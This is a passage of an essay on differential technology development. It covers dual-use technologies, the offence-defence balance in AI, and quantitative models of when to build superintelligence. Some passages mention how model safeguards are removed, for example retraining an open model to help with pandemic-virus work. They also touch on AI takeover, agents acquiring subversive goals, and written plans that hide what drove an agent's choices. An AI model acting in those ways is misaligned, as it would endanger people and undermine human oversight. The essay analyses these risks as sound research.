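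Even vaccines can help an attacker. A government could deny a vaccine to some group, or vaccinate its own soldiers before releasing a disease. Nielsen mentions accounts of invaders who deliberately spread smallpox among native populations, relying on their own immunity. He still thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance, but can imagine someone disputing this for a vaccine that a state develops as part of a biological weapons programme.

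There are also arguments for and against geoengineering, or deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate. Many people see it as a possible defence against climate change. The climate scientist Alan Robock has warned that putting reflective particles in the stratosphere could disrupt the Indian monsoon and with it the food supply of a large share of humanity. In 2019 Bostrom gave some forms of geoengineering as an example of what not to develop, namely those that would let random individuals drastically change the climate on their own.

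Nielsen's remaining example is the brain-computer interface, and his view of it seems to have shifted. In January 2024 he included these devices in his suggestions for practical DTD, but warned about who would control them. Fifteen months later, in *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) wrote that technologies for enhancing people seem likely to increase the danger. More capable minds, whether biological or artificial, would be better at discovering catastrophic technologies.

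What people fear at the time also affects what they count as protective. In 2002, when many people were worried about nanotechnology, Bostrom recommended superintelligence as a protection against it. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence DTD, so he asks whether DTD is well enough defined to be a useful category. Existing technologies are often easy to classify, as with flame-retardant building materials or aircraft safety engineering. But advocates of DTD mostly want to judge the long-run effects of new technologies, which is much harder.

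These disagreements are a bigger problem for lists that only name technologies than for DTD itself. Several are about who would have the technology or which version people would build, so an entry is easier to judge the more it specifies. For example, people who disagree about "vaccines" or "geoengineering" might agree about a vaccine stockpile open to every country, or about a method of cooling the planet that no individual could use alone.

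### When people can foresee the effects

Inventors and officials have sometimes misjudged the military effects of a technology. When someone asked Hiram Maxim whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he replied that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Officials told him that the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber. Sandberg, who tells both stories, asks what hope anyone else has if Cold War censors couldn't recognize the military value of stealth technology.

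Sandberg argues that people can foresee the effects of some technologies well enough to act, even if they fail with others. It is fairly obvious that solar power is roughly good and that a new long-lived poison is roughly bad. *Risk-sensitive innovation* likewise describes anticipation as "sometimes viable". Sandberg also gives three conditions that make anticipation easier.

A technology's risk is easier to foresee when it comes from a defining feature of the technology. Long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. Research that makes a pathogen more transmissible is also plainly dangerous, because the modified pathogen could infect more people.

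A technology's effects are also easier to predict if it improves in small steps, because people can extrapolate from earlier versions. Sandberg thinks it is very foreseeable that large language models will make new kinds of scams and disinformation possible by scaling up what earlier language software could do. Similarly, the steadily falling cost of reading DNA suggests that it will eventually be almost impossible for people to keep their genomes private.

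The last condition is that the technology spreads slowly or unevenly, so that people can watch its effects and respond. Cars spread this way, which gave engineers time to develop safety features. But engineers learned much of what they knew about car safety from accidents, and learning from accidents is of little use for a technology whose first serious accident could be a global catastrophe.

A proposed protection can fail even if the danger was foreseen. Sandberg wants protective technologies to act directly on the problem, for example by providing a simple way to undo an otherwise irreversible change. He also wants their results to be judged by fairly uncontroversial criteria. Human enhancement does badly on this second requirement because people disagree about what would count as an improvement.

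A substitute can meet these requirements and still cause harm. Manufacturers replaced the poisonous ammonia in early refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which Nielsen describes as a case of the market working well to reduce risk, though not to eliminate it. CFCs removed a direct danger to the user, and anyone could confirm that they did, so a list of substitute technologies from the 1930s would reasonably have included them. In the 1970s Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland discovered that chlorine from CFCs destroys the ozone layer, which nobody would have found earlier by checking for known dangers.

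### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge stated the general problem in 1980. Early in a technology's development, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then, companies and customers depend on the technology and will defend it.

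The dilemma is a particular problem for DTD because the order in which two technologies arrive is easiest to change when both are at an early stage, which is also when a list of protective technologies is most likely to be wrong.

Experience since 1980 has been better than a strict reading of the dilemma suggests. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, a new technology often causes harm in a familiar way. A new kind of engine may still emit pollutants whose effects scientists already understand, so regulators needn't wait to see what it does. Most of the major successes in environmental protection over the previous forty years involved familiar harms like these, though regulators usually acted late.

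Strong control can also make up for weak knowledge. Collingridge thought that nuclear power showed his dilemma most clearly, because nobody could reliably calculate the chance of a rare, complicated failure. But nuclear power stations are few, technically competent organisations run them, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. The article compares about 35 deaths soon after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and a projected 4,000 from later cancers, with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal-fired plants in 2010 alone. Three Chernobyls a year would have killed about 12,100 people, still fewer than those coal plants did. The article acknowledges that a few decades of experience can't rule out something worse, but the dilemma didn't make nuclear power unmanageable.

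A technology is difficult to judge when knowledge and control are both weak. This is likely when it has many possible uses, because its effects depend on how people use it. Nobody could have learned how smartphones would affect road safety by examining a smartphone. The article places AI, nanotechnology and synthetic biology in an even harder group, because each name covers a varied and changing collection of methods. A rule about "AI" may restrict harmless systems and miss dangerous ones. Sandberg similarly concludes that the effects of general-purpose technologies are unpredictable and often a complicated mix of good and bad.

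A good reason to prefer narrow entries is that they are easier to judge. A system that tests wastewater for new pathogens has a known purpose, and people can count the outbreaks it detects. An entry such as "superintelligence" covers nearly everything anyone might do with it.

Genus and Stirling complain that researchers often cite Collingridge's dilemma but pay less attention to his remedies. He recommended keeping options open by supporting several technologies at once. He also favoured systems that tolerate error, and preferred many small units to a few large, specialised ones. On this view, a funder who isn't sure which technologies belong on a list should choose ones that are easy to abandon or repair.

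Sandbrink and colleagues wrote that DTD may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology, which offers another way around the dilemma. With clean energy, for example, people already understood the harm from fossil fuels, so there was little doubt about what to replace, and a cheaper substitute gave users a reason to switch without a ban. This works for damage that builds up over decades, but it would not work for a virus that could kill millions of people in its first year.

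### Offence and defence in AI

Even a narrow AI application may use capabilities that attackers want. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) treat most AI technology as neutral. They identify six factors that affect whether people use it mainly to harm society or to protect it, using disinformation as an example. The table shows how each factor can help either side.

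| Factor | How it can help people spread disinformation | How it can help people resist it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw capability | A model with medical knowledge writes convincing false advice | The same knowledge lets it find subtle errors |
| Access and control | A cheap public model lets anyone produce propaganda | Wide access also reaches people who build detectors |
| Adaptability | Users retrain a model to remove its filters | Defenders retrain it to recognise new tactics |
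| Method of release | Anyone can download an open model and use it unobserved | Developers who control access can notice misuse |
| Safeguards | Weak filters let harmful requests through | Refusals and monitoring reduce the supply |
| Social and political setting | An election in an unstable country attracts foreign interference | Enforced labelling rules help readers judge what they see |

Corsi and colleagues think that attackers often have a natural advantage because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. They also note that the factors interact. For example, tight control of access can limit the harm from a very capable model, but it also limits defensive uses. Their framework has no way to add the factors up, and they call for measurable indicators of each one.

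In cybersecurity, the same tool can help both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for finding weaknesses in software may also help attackers exploit them, and that defensive work can shift the balance between attack and defense in unpredictable ways. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes a future in which capable AI attackers are widely available and defenders use them to test their own products before release. If the results are bad enough, a company can decide not to offer the product.

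Whether a tool benefits attackers or defenders may depend on who gets it first. Suppose a tool finds 100 flaws in a program and engineers can fix ten a week. If both sides get it on the same day, the attackers have 100 flaws to choose from, but if the defenders get it eight weeks earlier, only 20 remain. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) is about this kind of head start, which it calls "differential access".

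To decide who should have access to a model, a developer would ideally estimate how it would change the balance between attackers and defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* considers this so difficult that it recommends using the model's capability level instead, judged by how much expertise a person would need to do the same tasks. This is practical, but a model that gets better at finding flaws will score higher whether attackers or defenders use it, so the score indicates how much is at stake but not which side gains.

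### Whether extra effort brings a technology forward

A useful technology doesn't need a funder's help if it would arrive just as soon anyway. Counterfactual acceleration is how much sooner a technology arrives because of the extra effort. If a project delivers a tool in two years, and someone else would have delivered it in two and a half, the counterfactual acceleration is six months.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt find it hard to imagine bringing an important AI application forward by decades. They think fashionable or obviously profitable applications might arrive a few weeks or months sooner, while those that are harder to envision or have less commercial appeal might arrive many months or even years sooner.

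Forethought describes three obstacles to speeding up a protective technology. Companies may already be pursuing the best opportunities, or may cut back their own work in response to a subsidised project. Later AI systems may be able to repeat today's work at almost no cost. New models may also make the work obsolete, as deep learning did to earlier translation software.

Nielsen's account of when markets supply safety helps identify where the first obstacle is weakest. The de Havilland Comet was the first commercial jet airliner, and three crashed in its first year. Customers could see the danger, the aircraft never really recovered, and other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer ones. Markets do much worse when the harm falls on third parties, comes much later, or is hard to measure. A funder is therefore more likely to make a difference with pandemic monitoring than with a product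 whose failure would immediately hurt the buyer. Sandberg's simpler rule of thumb is that it is often a good sign if a technology is unglamorous.

Forethought also suggests work that AI will automate relatively slowly, such as experiments limited by how fast living things grow. To avoid obsolescence, it prefers short-term projects, or general resources such as good datasets, over software designed around one model. Because the market's response can cancel out a funder's effort, a funder could also aim to prompt that response by demonstrating that an application is valuable and letting companies take over.

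Many gains will still be temporary, but a short lead may be enough if it comes at the right time. Suppose a project puts a defensive tool twelve months ahead of where it would have been, and competitors halve the lead every year. After three years, the lead is six weeks. If the danger the tool protects against arrives in the first year, the lead could put protection in place beforehand. If the danger arrives in the third year, the project will have achieved very little.

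Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that when AI is improving quickly, its capabilities can change a lot in a few months. This makes a short lead more valuable but the right moment harder to predict. A funder has to guess when the tool would have arrived anyway, how fast the lead will shrink and when the danger will come, and a mistake about any of these can make the project worthless.

### Whether the work also speeds up AI in general

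Forethought separately considers whether accelerating a protective application would bring forward "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world on a very large scale. If it would, the benefit of having the application earlier has to outweigh what people would have achieved with the lost preparation time. Forethought notes that people disagree about how serious this loss of time would be.

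The comparison is easier to see with symbols. Let B be the reduction in the chance of catastrophe from having the application earlier, m the number of months by which the work brings forward transformative AI, and v the reduction in risk from each extra month of preparation. The work is worthwhile if

B > m × v

In a hypothetical case where an application would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and each month of preparation would lower it by 0.25 points, the work is worthwhile if it shortens the time for preparation by less than eight months.

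Preparation includes more than technical research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) discusses what happens when AI systems take over AI research and development. Governments might respond to the faster progress with hasty restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. Automation could also bring defences sooner, so its overall effect depends partly on whether offensive or defensive capabilities arrive first.

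Delay has costs of its own if advanced AI would protect people from other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes this argument about superintelligence, with synthetic biology and nanotechnology as the main other dangers. It concludes that delay will tend to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the others combined, and to increase it if not. If h is the risk that these other dangers add each month until advanced AI ends them, the condition becomes

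B > m × (v − h)

With h at 0.05 points a month, the break-even point in the example rises from eight months to ten. If h is larger than v, the right-hand side is negative, and bringing AI forward is an advantage in itself. A large AI risk is no reason to wait if extra time would do nothing to reduce it, so the size of the risk isn't quite the right thing to compare.

Some of the most serious doubts concern AI safety work itself. Nielsen wrote in 2024 that he and many others had argued that certain alignment and safety work had plausibly sped up superintelligence and might have done harm. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it to give answers people prefer. Safety researchers, including Paul Christiano, helped develop this method, and AI companies later used it to turn language models into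 popular chatbots.

In his 2025 talk, Nielsen made the same criticism of much alignment work, which he thinks speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities while leaving the world just as vulnerable to dangerous technologies. Developers can reuse the techniques for making a safe model to make a less safe one more cheaply. Others can remove a model's safeguards afterwards. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that for a few hundred dollars he could retrain an openly available model to be far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus.

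The charge isn't enough reason to take alignment off the lists. Nielsen himself had written in 2024 that successful alignment work is an example of DTD, and a safeguard that some people can remove may still prevent accidents among those who keep it. The reasoning about counterfactual acceleration applies to harms as well as benefits. If companies would soon have discovered human feedback training without safety researchers, those researchers did little to speed up AI, but they also deserve little credit for the method's safety benefits.

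### A negotiation tool and automated alignment research

Both applications in the table are on Forethought's 2025 list. For each, people could measure part of what they need to know but would have to guess the rest.

| Application and question | What people could measure | What they would have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiation tool: does it reduce risk? | Whether trial users reach more and better agreements | Whether those agreements help or harm everyone else |
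| Negotiation tool: does effort bring it forward? | Performance with and without the funded work | When governments would have adopted a similar tool |
| Negotiation tool: does it speed up AI? | Staff and money that move to the project | How much investment in AI the publicity attracts |
| Alignment research: does it reduce risk? | How often the system finds flaws that researchers have planted | Whether it would find unknown flaws in a more capable model |
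| Alignment research: does effort bring it forward? | Computing power that companies give to safety research | What they would have given without outside pressure |
| Alignment research: does it speed up AI? | Whether the same system is good at capability research | How much earlier advanced AI arrives, and what the lost time was worth |

The main doubt about the negotiation tool is whether it would reduce risk. A system that helps two AI companies agree to slow down could equally help them agree to raise prices. In 1884 and 1885, European powers negotiated rules in Berlin for claiming territory in Africa. The negotiation went well by the usual measures, but no African government took part. A funder would therefore need to know who is likely to use the tool, and whether it takes account of people who are not part of the negotiation.

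Businesses would presumably pay for help with ordinary contracts, so tools with basic bargaining skills will probably be developed without philanthropy. Companies have less commercial reason to build a version that rival governments would trust with their secrets. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest investing in benchmarks for negotiation tools, and say that for some applications the most useful work may be building a trusted brand or preparing institutions to adopt them. That trust could outlast the model inside the tool, so obsolescence is less of a worry.

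Negotiation tools probably have a negligible effect on general AI. Forethought considers them peripheral to the main lines of AI progress. They could shorten timelines by adding to the hype, but they could also lengthen them by drawing talented people away from other AI work. Even if they brought transformative AI forward by a week on net, the harm in the earlier example would be only about 0.06 percentage points.

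Automated alignment research is plainly meant to protect, although it does more to prevent accidents and loss of control than to stop people who deliberately build a dangerous system. But Forethought warns that automating research in one area may help to automate it in another. An AI system that can plan experiments, write code and interpret results for alignment research could do the same for capabilities research.

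The effect depends a great deal on how people speed up the research, so the method can decide whether an entry belongs on the list. Building better research agents could accelerate both protective work and other work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also suggest persuading companies to give important applications more computing power. If a company raised safety research's share of its computing power from 10% to 20%, that research would have twice as much and everything else about 11% less. This would speed up protective work while slightly slowing the rest.

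Two funders could agree on all the technical facts about a better research agent and still reach opposite decisions. Suppose both think it would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and bring advanced AI forward by six months, and that other dangers are negligible. A funder who values a month of preparation at 0.2 points would put the loss at 1.2 points and support the project. One who values it at 0.5 points would put the loss at 3 points and refuse. No experiment can settle in advance what those months are worth. Nielsen recommends that independent people with different backgrounds evaluate such work regularly, which would at least show how far apart their guesses are.

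## Whether the lists assume that general AI comes first

How much lost preparation time matters depends partly on whether protection needs more capable general AI. Someone drawing up a list might want general AI early because it would protect people, which gives them a reason to speed up AI research. They might instead expect it to come anyway and plan to use it, in which case they should prepare applications in advance. Or they might think that protection can do without it, in which case they can start building with what already exists.

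Of the writers below, only Bostrom in 2002 clearly asked for general AI to come first, and even his list includes masks, vaccines and other entries that don't depend on it.

### What each author assumes

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that "getting superintelligence early is desirable because it would help diminish other risks". In particular, he wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology, because it could speed up defences against nanorobots, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. He admitted that superintelligence had dangers of its own, but thought people would have to face them "at some point no matter what".

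He allowed one possible exception. Nanotechnology would make it much easier to copy a human mind into a computer, which he called uploading, so someone who wants the first superintelligence to be an uploaded person rather than an artificial system might prefer nanotechnology to come first.

Bostrom's argument works best if superintelligence is about equally dangerous whenever it arrives. Sandberg doesn't assume this. He writes that "disastrous consequences seem likely" if powerful AI comes before anyone has a method of ensuring its safety, so he wants the safety methods first. He also reports the case for a "cautious but speedy approach", which is that the world is already vulnerable and a long wait would be dangerous too, but he doesn't take a side. One of his reasons for doubt is that humans are superintelligent compared with most animals, yet our inventions often surprise us. Most of the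 entries on his list, such as better screening of DNA orders, could go ahead without superintelligence.

Nielsen's position is less clear. He objected that superintelligence might help offence more than defence, but he wrote in the same notes that he was coming to think it "at least plausible" that using superintelligence for DTD "may be absolutely essential", a prospect he called unsettling. The two views are compatible, since people may need superintelligence even if they can't count on it to favour defenders. Nielsen also points out that DTD assumes "the cure for technology is more technology", and that this shifts power within a society towards technocrats. Superintelligence would presumably shift it much further than a better vaccine would.

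The AI Objectives Institute relies least on further progress in general AI. It planned "no additional research into scaling the capabilities of the models we apply". However, it didn't expect progress to stop, and its goals mention "current and future AI". It also depends on general capabilities that other organisations have already built. Talk to the City, its tool for group deliberation, would be impossible without large language models.

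Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt assume that general AI progress will continue. They expect that "broad AI progress will drive the development of many applications", and they want the applications to work "as soon as underlying AI progress supports them". They don't ask for faster progress, and they call rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today. Much of their practical advice is about preparing for the next model, and some of that preparation would be wasted if AI progress stopped. For example, they suggest that people who work on important problems adopt standard templates and record examples of good work, so that AI systems can take over parts of the job later.

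Expecting general AI is not a good reason to leave every problem to it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) discusses dangers that may arrive before AI is capable enough to manage them. If a small group used AI of intermediate ability to take control of a country, other people couldn't use a later superintelligence to restore the balance of power, because the group would control the superintelligence. Tools that help people notice and resist such a takeover would have to run on models weaker than superintelligence.

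In other cases people might postpone the problem until they have better AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of an international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a while, so that people could first use superintelligence to work out how to govern space. Such an agreement would put general AI before another technology, as Bostrom did in 2002, but by delaying the other technology rather than hurrying AI.

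### Bostrom's argument in numbers

The earlier example, in which a ten-year protection gap with a hazard of 2% a year brought an 18.1% chance of catastrophe, can show how much AI risk it would be worth accepting to get superintelligence early. Suppose that superintelligence arrives at the start and halves every wait. The danger then comes in year 2.5 instead of year 5, and protection in year 7.5 instead of year 15. The gap is five years long, and the chance of catastrophe falls to

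1 − exp(−0.02 × 5) = 9.5%

This leaves out the chance that the superintelligence itself causes a catastrophe when it arrives. If that one-time risk is r, people have to survive both dangers, and the total risk is

total = 1 − (1 − r) × exp(−0.02 × 5)

The total is back at 18.1% when r is about 9.5%. The same number appears twice because this AI removes five years of danger and leaves five. In general, with a yearly hazard h, the break-even risk is

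r = 1 − exp(−h × years removed from the gap)

The table shows how it changes with the power of the AI and the size of the hazard.

| What AI does to the ten-year gap | Gap that remains | Break-even AI risk, hazard of 2% a year | Break-even AI risk, hazard of 0.4% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cuts it to a half | 5 years | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| Cuts it to a quarter | 2.5 years | 13.9% | 3.0% |
| Cuts it to a tenth | 1 year | 16.5% | 3.5% |
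| Closes it | None | 18.1% | 3.9% |

Even an AI that closed the gap completely would not be worth a risk above 18.1%, the total risk it could remove. The acceptable AI risk depends more on the hazard than on the power of the AI. A hazard of 0.4% a year is close to the highest figure that Clancy took from subject experts for an engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of the world's population. At that level, halving the gap is worth an AI risk of only 2%. Even 2% is too high, because most people would survive many such pandemics, while a superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill everyone.

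The AI also has to arrive in time. If it came in year 10 and halved the remaining five years, it would remove only two and a half years of danger, and the break-even risk would be 4.9%.

Researchers' estimates of the actual risk fall on both sides of 9.5%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports that median forecasts of human extinction from superintelligence are often around 5%. But in data covering more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% see at least a 10% chance of outcomes about as bad, such as a permanent loss of human control. The paper uses 15% in its own model.

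These estimates aren't quite what the calculation needs, because Bostrom thought people would face the risk from superintelligence sooner or later anyway. If so, the cost of having it early is only the extra risk. Suppose the alternative is to get superintelligence after year 15, when protection is already in place. Having it at the start is then better if

(1 − early risk) / (1 − late risk) > exp(−0.02 × 5)

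If the late risk is 10%, early superintelligence is better as long as the early risk is below 18.6%. If the two risks are equal, early superintelligence is better at any level of risk below 100%. Bostrom's case is therefore stronger than the 9.5% break-even suggests, if superintelligence is inevitable and extra years of preparation would make it only slightly safer.

Nielsen's objection can defeat the argument even if the AI itself is perfectly safe. If AI halves the gap but also triples the yearly hazard by helping attackers, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−0.06 × 5), or 25.9%, which is higher than without superintelligence.

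Nobody knows how much AI would help attackers. In cybersecurity, where there is some evidence, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI has so far mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger and has not created new kinds. It leaves open whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, and says this depends partly on who gets access to models, which research gets funding and which standards developers must meet before release.

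### Whether delay makes AI safer

Whether to wait for superintelligence depends on the balance between state risks, which add up over time, and step risks, which people face once. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, there is reason to end state risks as soon as possible, but no general reason to hurry or postpone a step. Postponing a step is useful if people can make it safer in the meantime.

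Stephen McAleese uses this distinction in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* and reaches nearly the opposite of Bostrom's 2002 conclusion. He treats superintelligence as a step risk. In 2022 he guessed that a superintelligence built immediately would have about a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. He then used Toby Ord's estimates to add up the state risks that people would still face in the meantime.

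| State risk | Chance of existential catastrophe per century |
| --- | --- |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |

Together these risks come to about 0.003% a year, so a year's delay would remove roughly 300 times as much risk as it added. McAleese thinks that if these were the only other dangers, people could wait a thousand years for superintelligence without building up much state risk.

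The strongest case for developing superintelligence early rests on the risks from other new technologies. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, and at 1 in 30 and 1 in 50 for two further groups of man-made risks. McAleese combines these into about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. An aligned superintelligence would probably help people get through these dangers, so it could be better to develop it before the other technologies.

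McAleese calls this "reordering". He objects mainly that hurrying AI leaves less time for alignment research, which could cancel the benefit or increase the total risk. He prefers to slow the other dangerous technologies, so that superintelligence still comes before them without arriving any sooner. This would take a lot of international coordination, which he concedes may be difficult to achieve. He thinks some delay to AI might still be worthwhile if that failed, though not a delay of hundreds of years.

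*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) gives a rule that helps to check this conclusion. To reach a good future, people have to survive until they launch a superintelligence, and then the launch has to go well. Each year of waiting lowers the chance of surviving until the launch by the background hazard, and raises the chance that the launch goes well. The rule is to keep waiting while the chance of a good launch grows by a larger percentage each year than the chance of surviving until the launch shrinks.

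With McAleese's figures, the chance that a launch goes well starts at 50%, and another year raises it to 51%. This is a relative increase of 2%, so waiting is initially worthwhile if the background hazard is below 2% a year. Ord's other man-made risks come to less than 0.1% a year if they are spread evenly over the century, and about 0.9% a year if they all fall within one decade. McAleese's conclusion therefore holds with his own numbers, and would still hold if alignment research were only half as productive as he guessed. With the 2% annual hazard in the nanotechnology example, the gain from waiting would equal the added risk. McAleese could therefore disagree with Bostrom's 2002 view about what to do mainly because the two expected different levels of danger from other technologies.

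Binder goes on to ask how much launch risk people should ever accept. Suppose the launch risk falls by a fraction c of its current value each year and the background hazard is h. The best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to

r = h / (h + c)

If c is 10% and h is 0.1%, people should wait until the risk is about 1%. But a government that cares mainly about its own survival would use a higher hazard, because a war could destroy it without ending humanity. With h at 1%, the government would launch at a risk of about 9%.

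This difference can make safety research backfire. For example, the government might be waiting because the risk is 12% when researchers publish a technique that reduces it to 5%. The government then launches at once, and everyone faces a 5% risk that could have been reduced to 1% by waiting longer. Binder's point is a problem for lists that treat every advance in AI safety as protective, though it doesn't apply if the government would have launched at 12% anyway.

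### Bostrom's later views

By 2014 Bostrom no longer thought that getting machine intelligence earlier was better, at least for humanity's long-run future. *Superintelligence 27* summarises his view that faster progress in computer hardware would bring machine intelligence sooner, "which is probably bad". A big reason was that he judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the step risk of AI. He also expected abundant hardware to let developers succeed by brute force, with less understanding of what they had built.

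The same guide includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei, who thinks the state risks may be higher than they look. There are around 10^22 stars within view, yet nobody has seen signs of another civilisation. Some step between a star forming and a civilisation spreading across space must therefore be extremely unlikely. This step is called the Great Filter. If it lies ahead of us, something usually destroys civilisations like ours. A rogue superintelligence probably isn't the cause, because it would spread through space as visibly as its makers would have. People should then worry more about other dangers, especially ones that come before AI.

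This is weak evidence for hurrying, because the unlikely step could just as well be the origin of life, which we have already passed. An AI could also destroy its makers and then remain on their planet.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, came back to the question with a different standard. He considered only the interests of people who already exist and left future generations for later work. From this point of view, he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would give them the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for good, which means about 1,400 years. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it still raises life expectancy when

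(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This is about ten times the break-even risk in the nanotechnology example, mostly because Bostrom now counts ordinary death as one of the dangers. An average of 40 years left means that each person has a 2.5% risk of dying each year, and that risk never ends without new medicine. The result also depends on a very large gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years to those 40, the acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%.

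These figures compare launching immediately with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting for AI to become safer, the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. An early launch is best if safety research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. In many cases the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

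Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk, because extinction would also prevent those generations from existing. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* at the online forum LessWrong, Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't endorse his narrower standard all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls this position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

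A late pause makes most sense if researchers can learn more from a nearly finished system than from its weaker predecessors. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents a model of this choice. Stronger models can make safety research more productive, and findings about weaker ones lose value as capability advances. If capability rises by an amount ΔF, the share of earlier knowledge that remains useful is

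share = exp(−d × ΔF)

where d measures how quickly findings go out of date. With d at 0.2 and a rise of three units, 55% is still useful. Both effects favour a later pause. But until the pause begins, people have less protection, and what they learn during it can't help with one-time dangers that development has already passed. General capability can therefore help with protection to some extent, by making safety research more productive, without being a reason to hurry the whole way to superintelligence.

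### Differential paradigm development

People who expect general AI to come anyway may still be able to influence what kind it is. Forethought uses the term "differential paradigm development" for efforts to help safer-looking approaches to AI research succeed. This is an AI-specific form of DTD, as is differential application development, which speeds up chosen uses of AI without changing the underlying models.

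Forethought's main example concerns agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers can build an agent by putting ordinary software, or "scaffolding", around a language model. The software might prompt the model for a plan, feed the plan back to it one step at a time and give the model access to other programs. Much of the work then takes place in text that people can read. Developers can also train the whole agent end to end by rewarding it for results, but its planning may then happen in internal calculations that are hard to interpret. Forethought prefers scaffolded agents because they are more transparent. However, a model's written plan may not reveal everything that influenced its choice.

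An approach can also be safer because of what it trains a system to do. Forethought thinks that rewarding a system for its behaviour is more likely to give it subversive goals than using a method that puts no direct pressure on its top-level planning. Or an approach might make a protective application easier to build. For example, if a system can trace its claims to the data they came from, developers can more easily turn it into a fact-checking tool.

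The case for working on paradigms rests on path dependence. Developers build on whatever foundations are available, so an early lead could last, as the light-water reactor's did, much longer than the few months by which a funder might speed up an application. Supporters of a safer paradigm could show what it can do, create benchmarks that reward its strengths (such as tests of honesty), or persuade users to ask for features it provides. Governments could subsidise it, or tax and regulate its rivals.

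Forethought also has several doubts. Some approaches may win because they work better, whatever anyone does to help the others. Wealthy companies often develop the dominant approaches, and competing with them could be very expensive. Better foundations may also speed up AI in general more than a single application would, which would again leave less time to prepare.

The AI Objectives Institute's Open Agency Architecture is an attempt at this kind of work. It divides a problem among limited components under human oversight. The institute thinks organisations like itself are well placed to explore alternatives because competition can lock large developers into their current approach. But the same competition is also an obstacle if an alternative can't make much difference until a large developer adopts it.

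The line between a paradigm and an application isn't sharp. A program that lets a language model use a web browser may begin as a product and become the base on which other developers build agents. Forethought suspects that the realistic opportunity is to give promising approaches enough early investment for a serious trial. It is less hopeful about continuing to fund an approach that would already have succeeded if it were going to.

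## What the named AI applications have needed in practice

Most of the applications were still proposals when Forethought and the Institute for Progress published their 2025 lists. Several have since produced results, so it is now possible to examine whether each used a narrow system for one task, a general model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, or both. Software security has the most results, and they cover attack as well as defence.

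### Proving that software can't crash

Developers often look for dangerous errors with "fuzzers", programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and record which ones make it crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for important open-source software. But a fuzzer can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A 16-byte input has 2^128 possible values, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years.

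In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every possible input, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. This work used to be very slow. The standard example is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system) with 8,700 lines of code. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That comes to about 435 lines of verified code per person per year.

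Anthropic and the company Theorem worked much faster in 2026, with Claude writing the proofs. They started from 239 existing fuzz tests in 123 OSS-Fuzz libraries and restated each test's expected outcome as a property of the compiled program, namely that it exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proof checker Rocq then checked Claude's proofs against these properties. The work took a few weeks, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

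Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the proofs at a billion lines. Reading them at one line a second would take 32 years, so people have to trust the checker.

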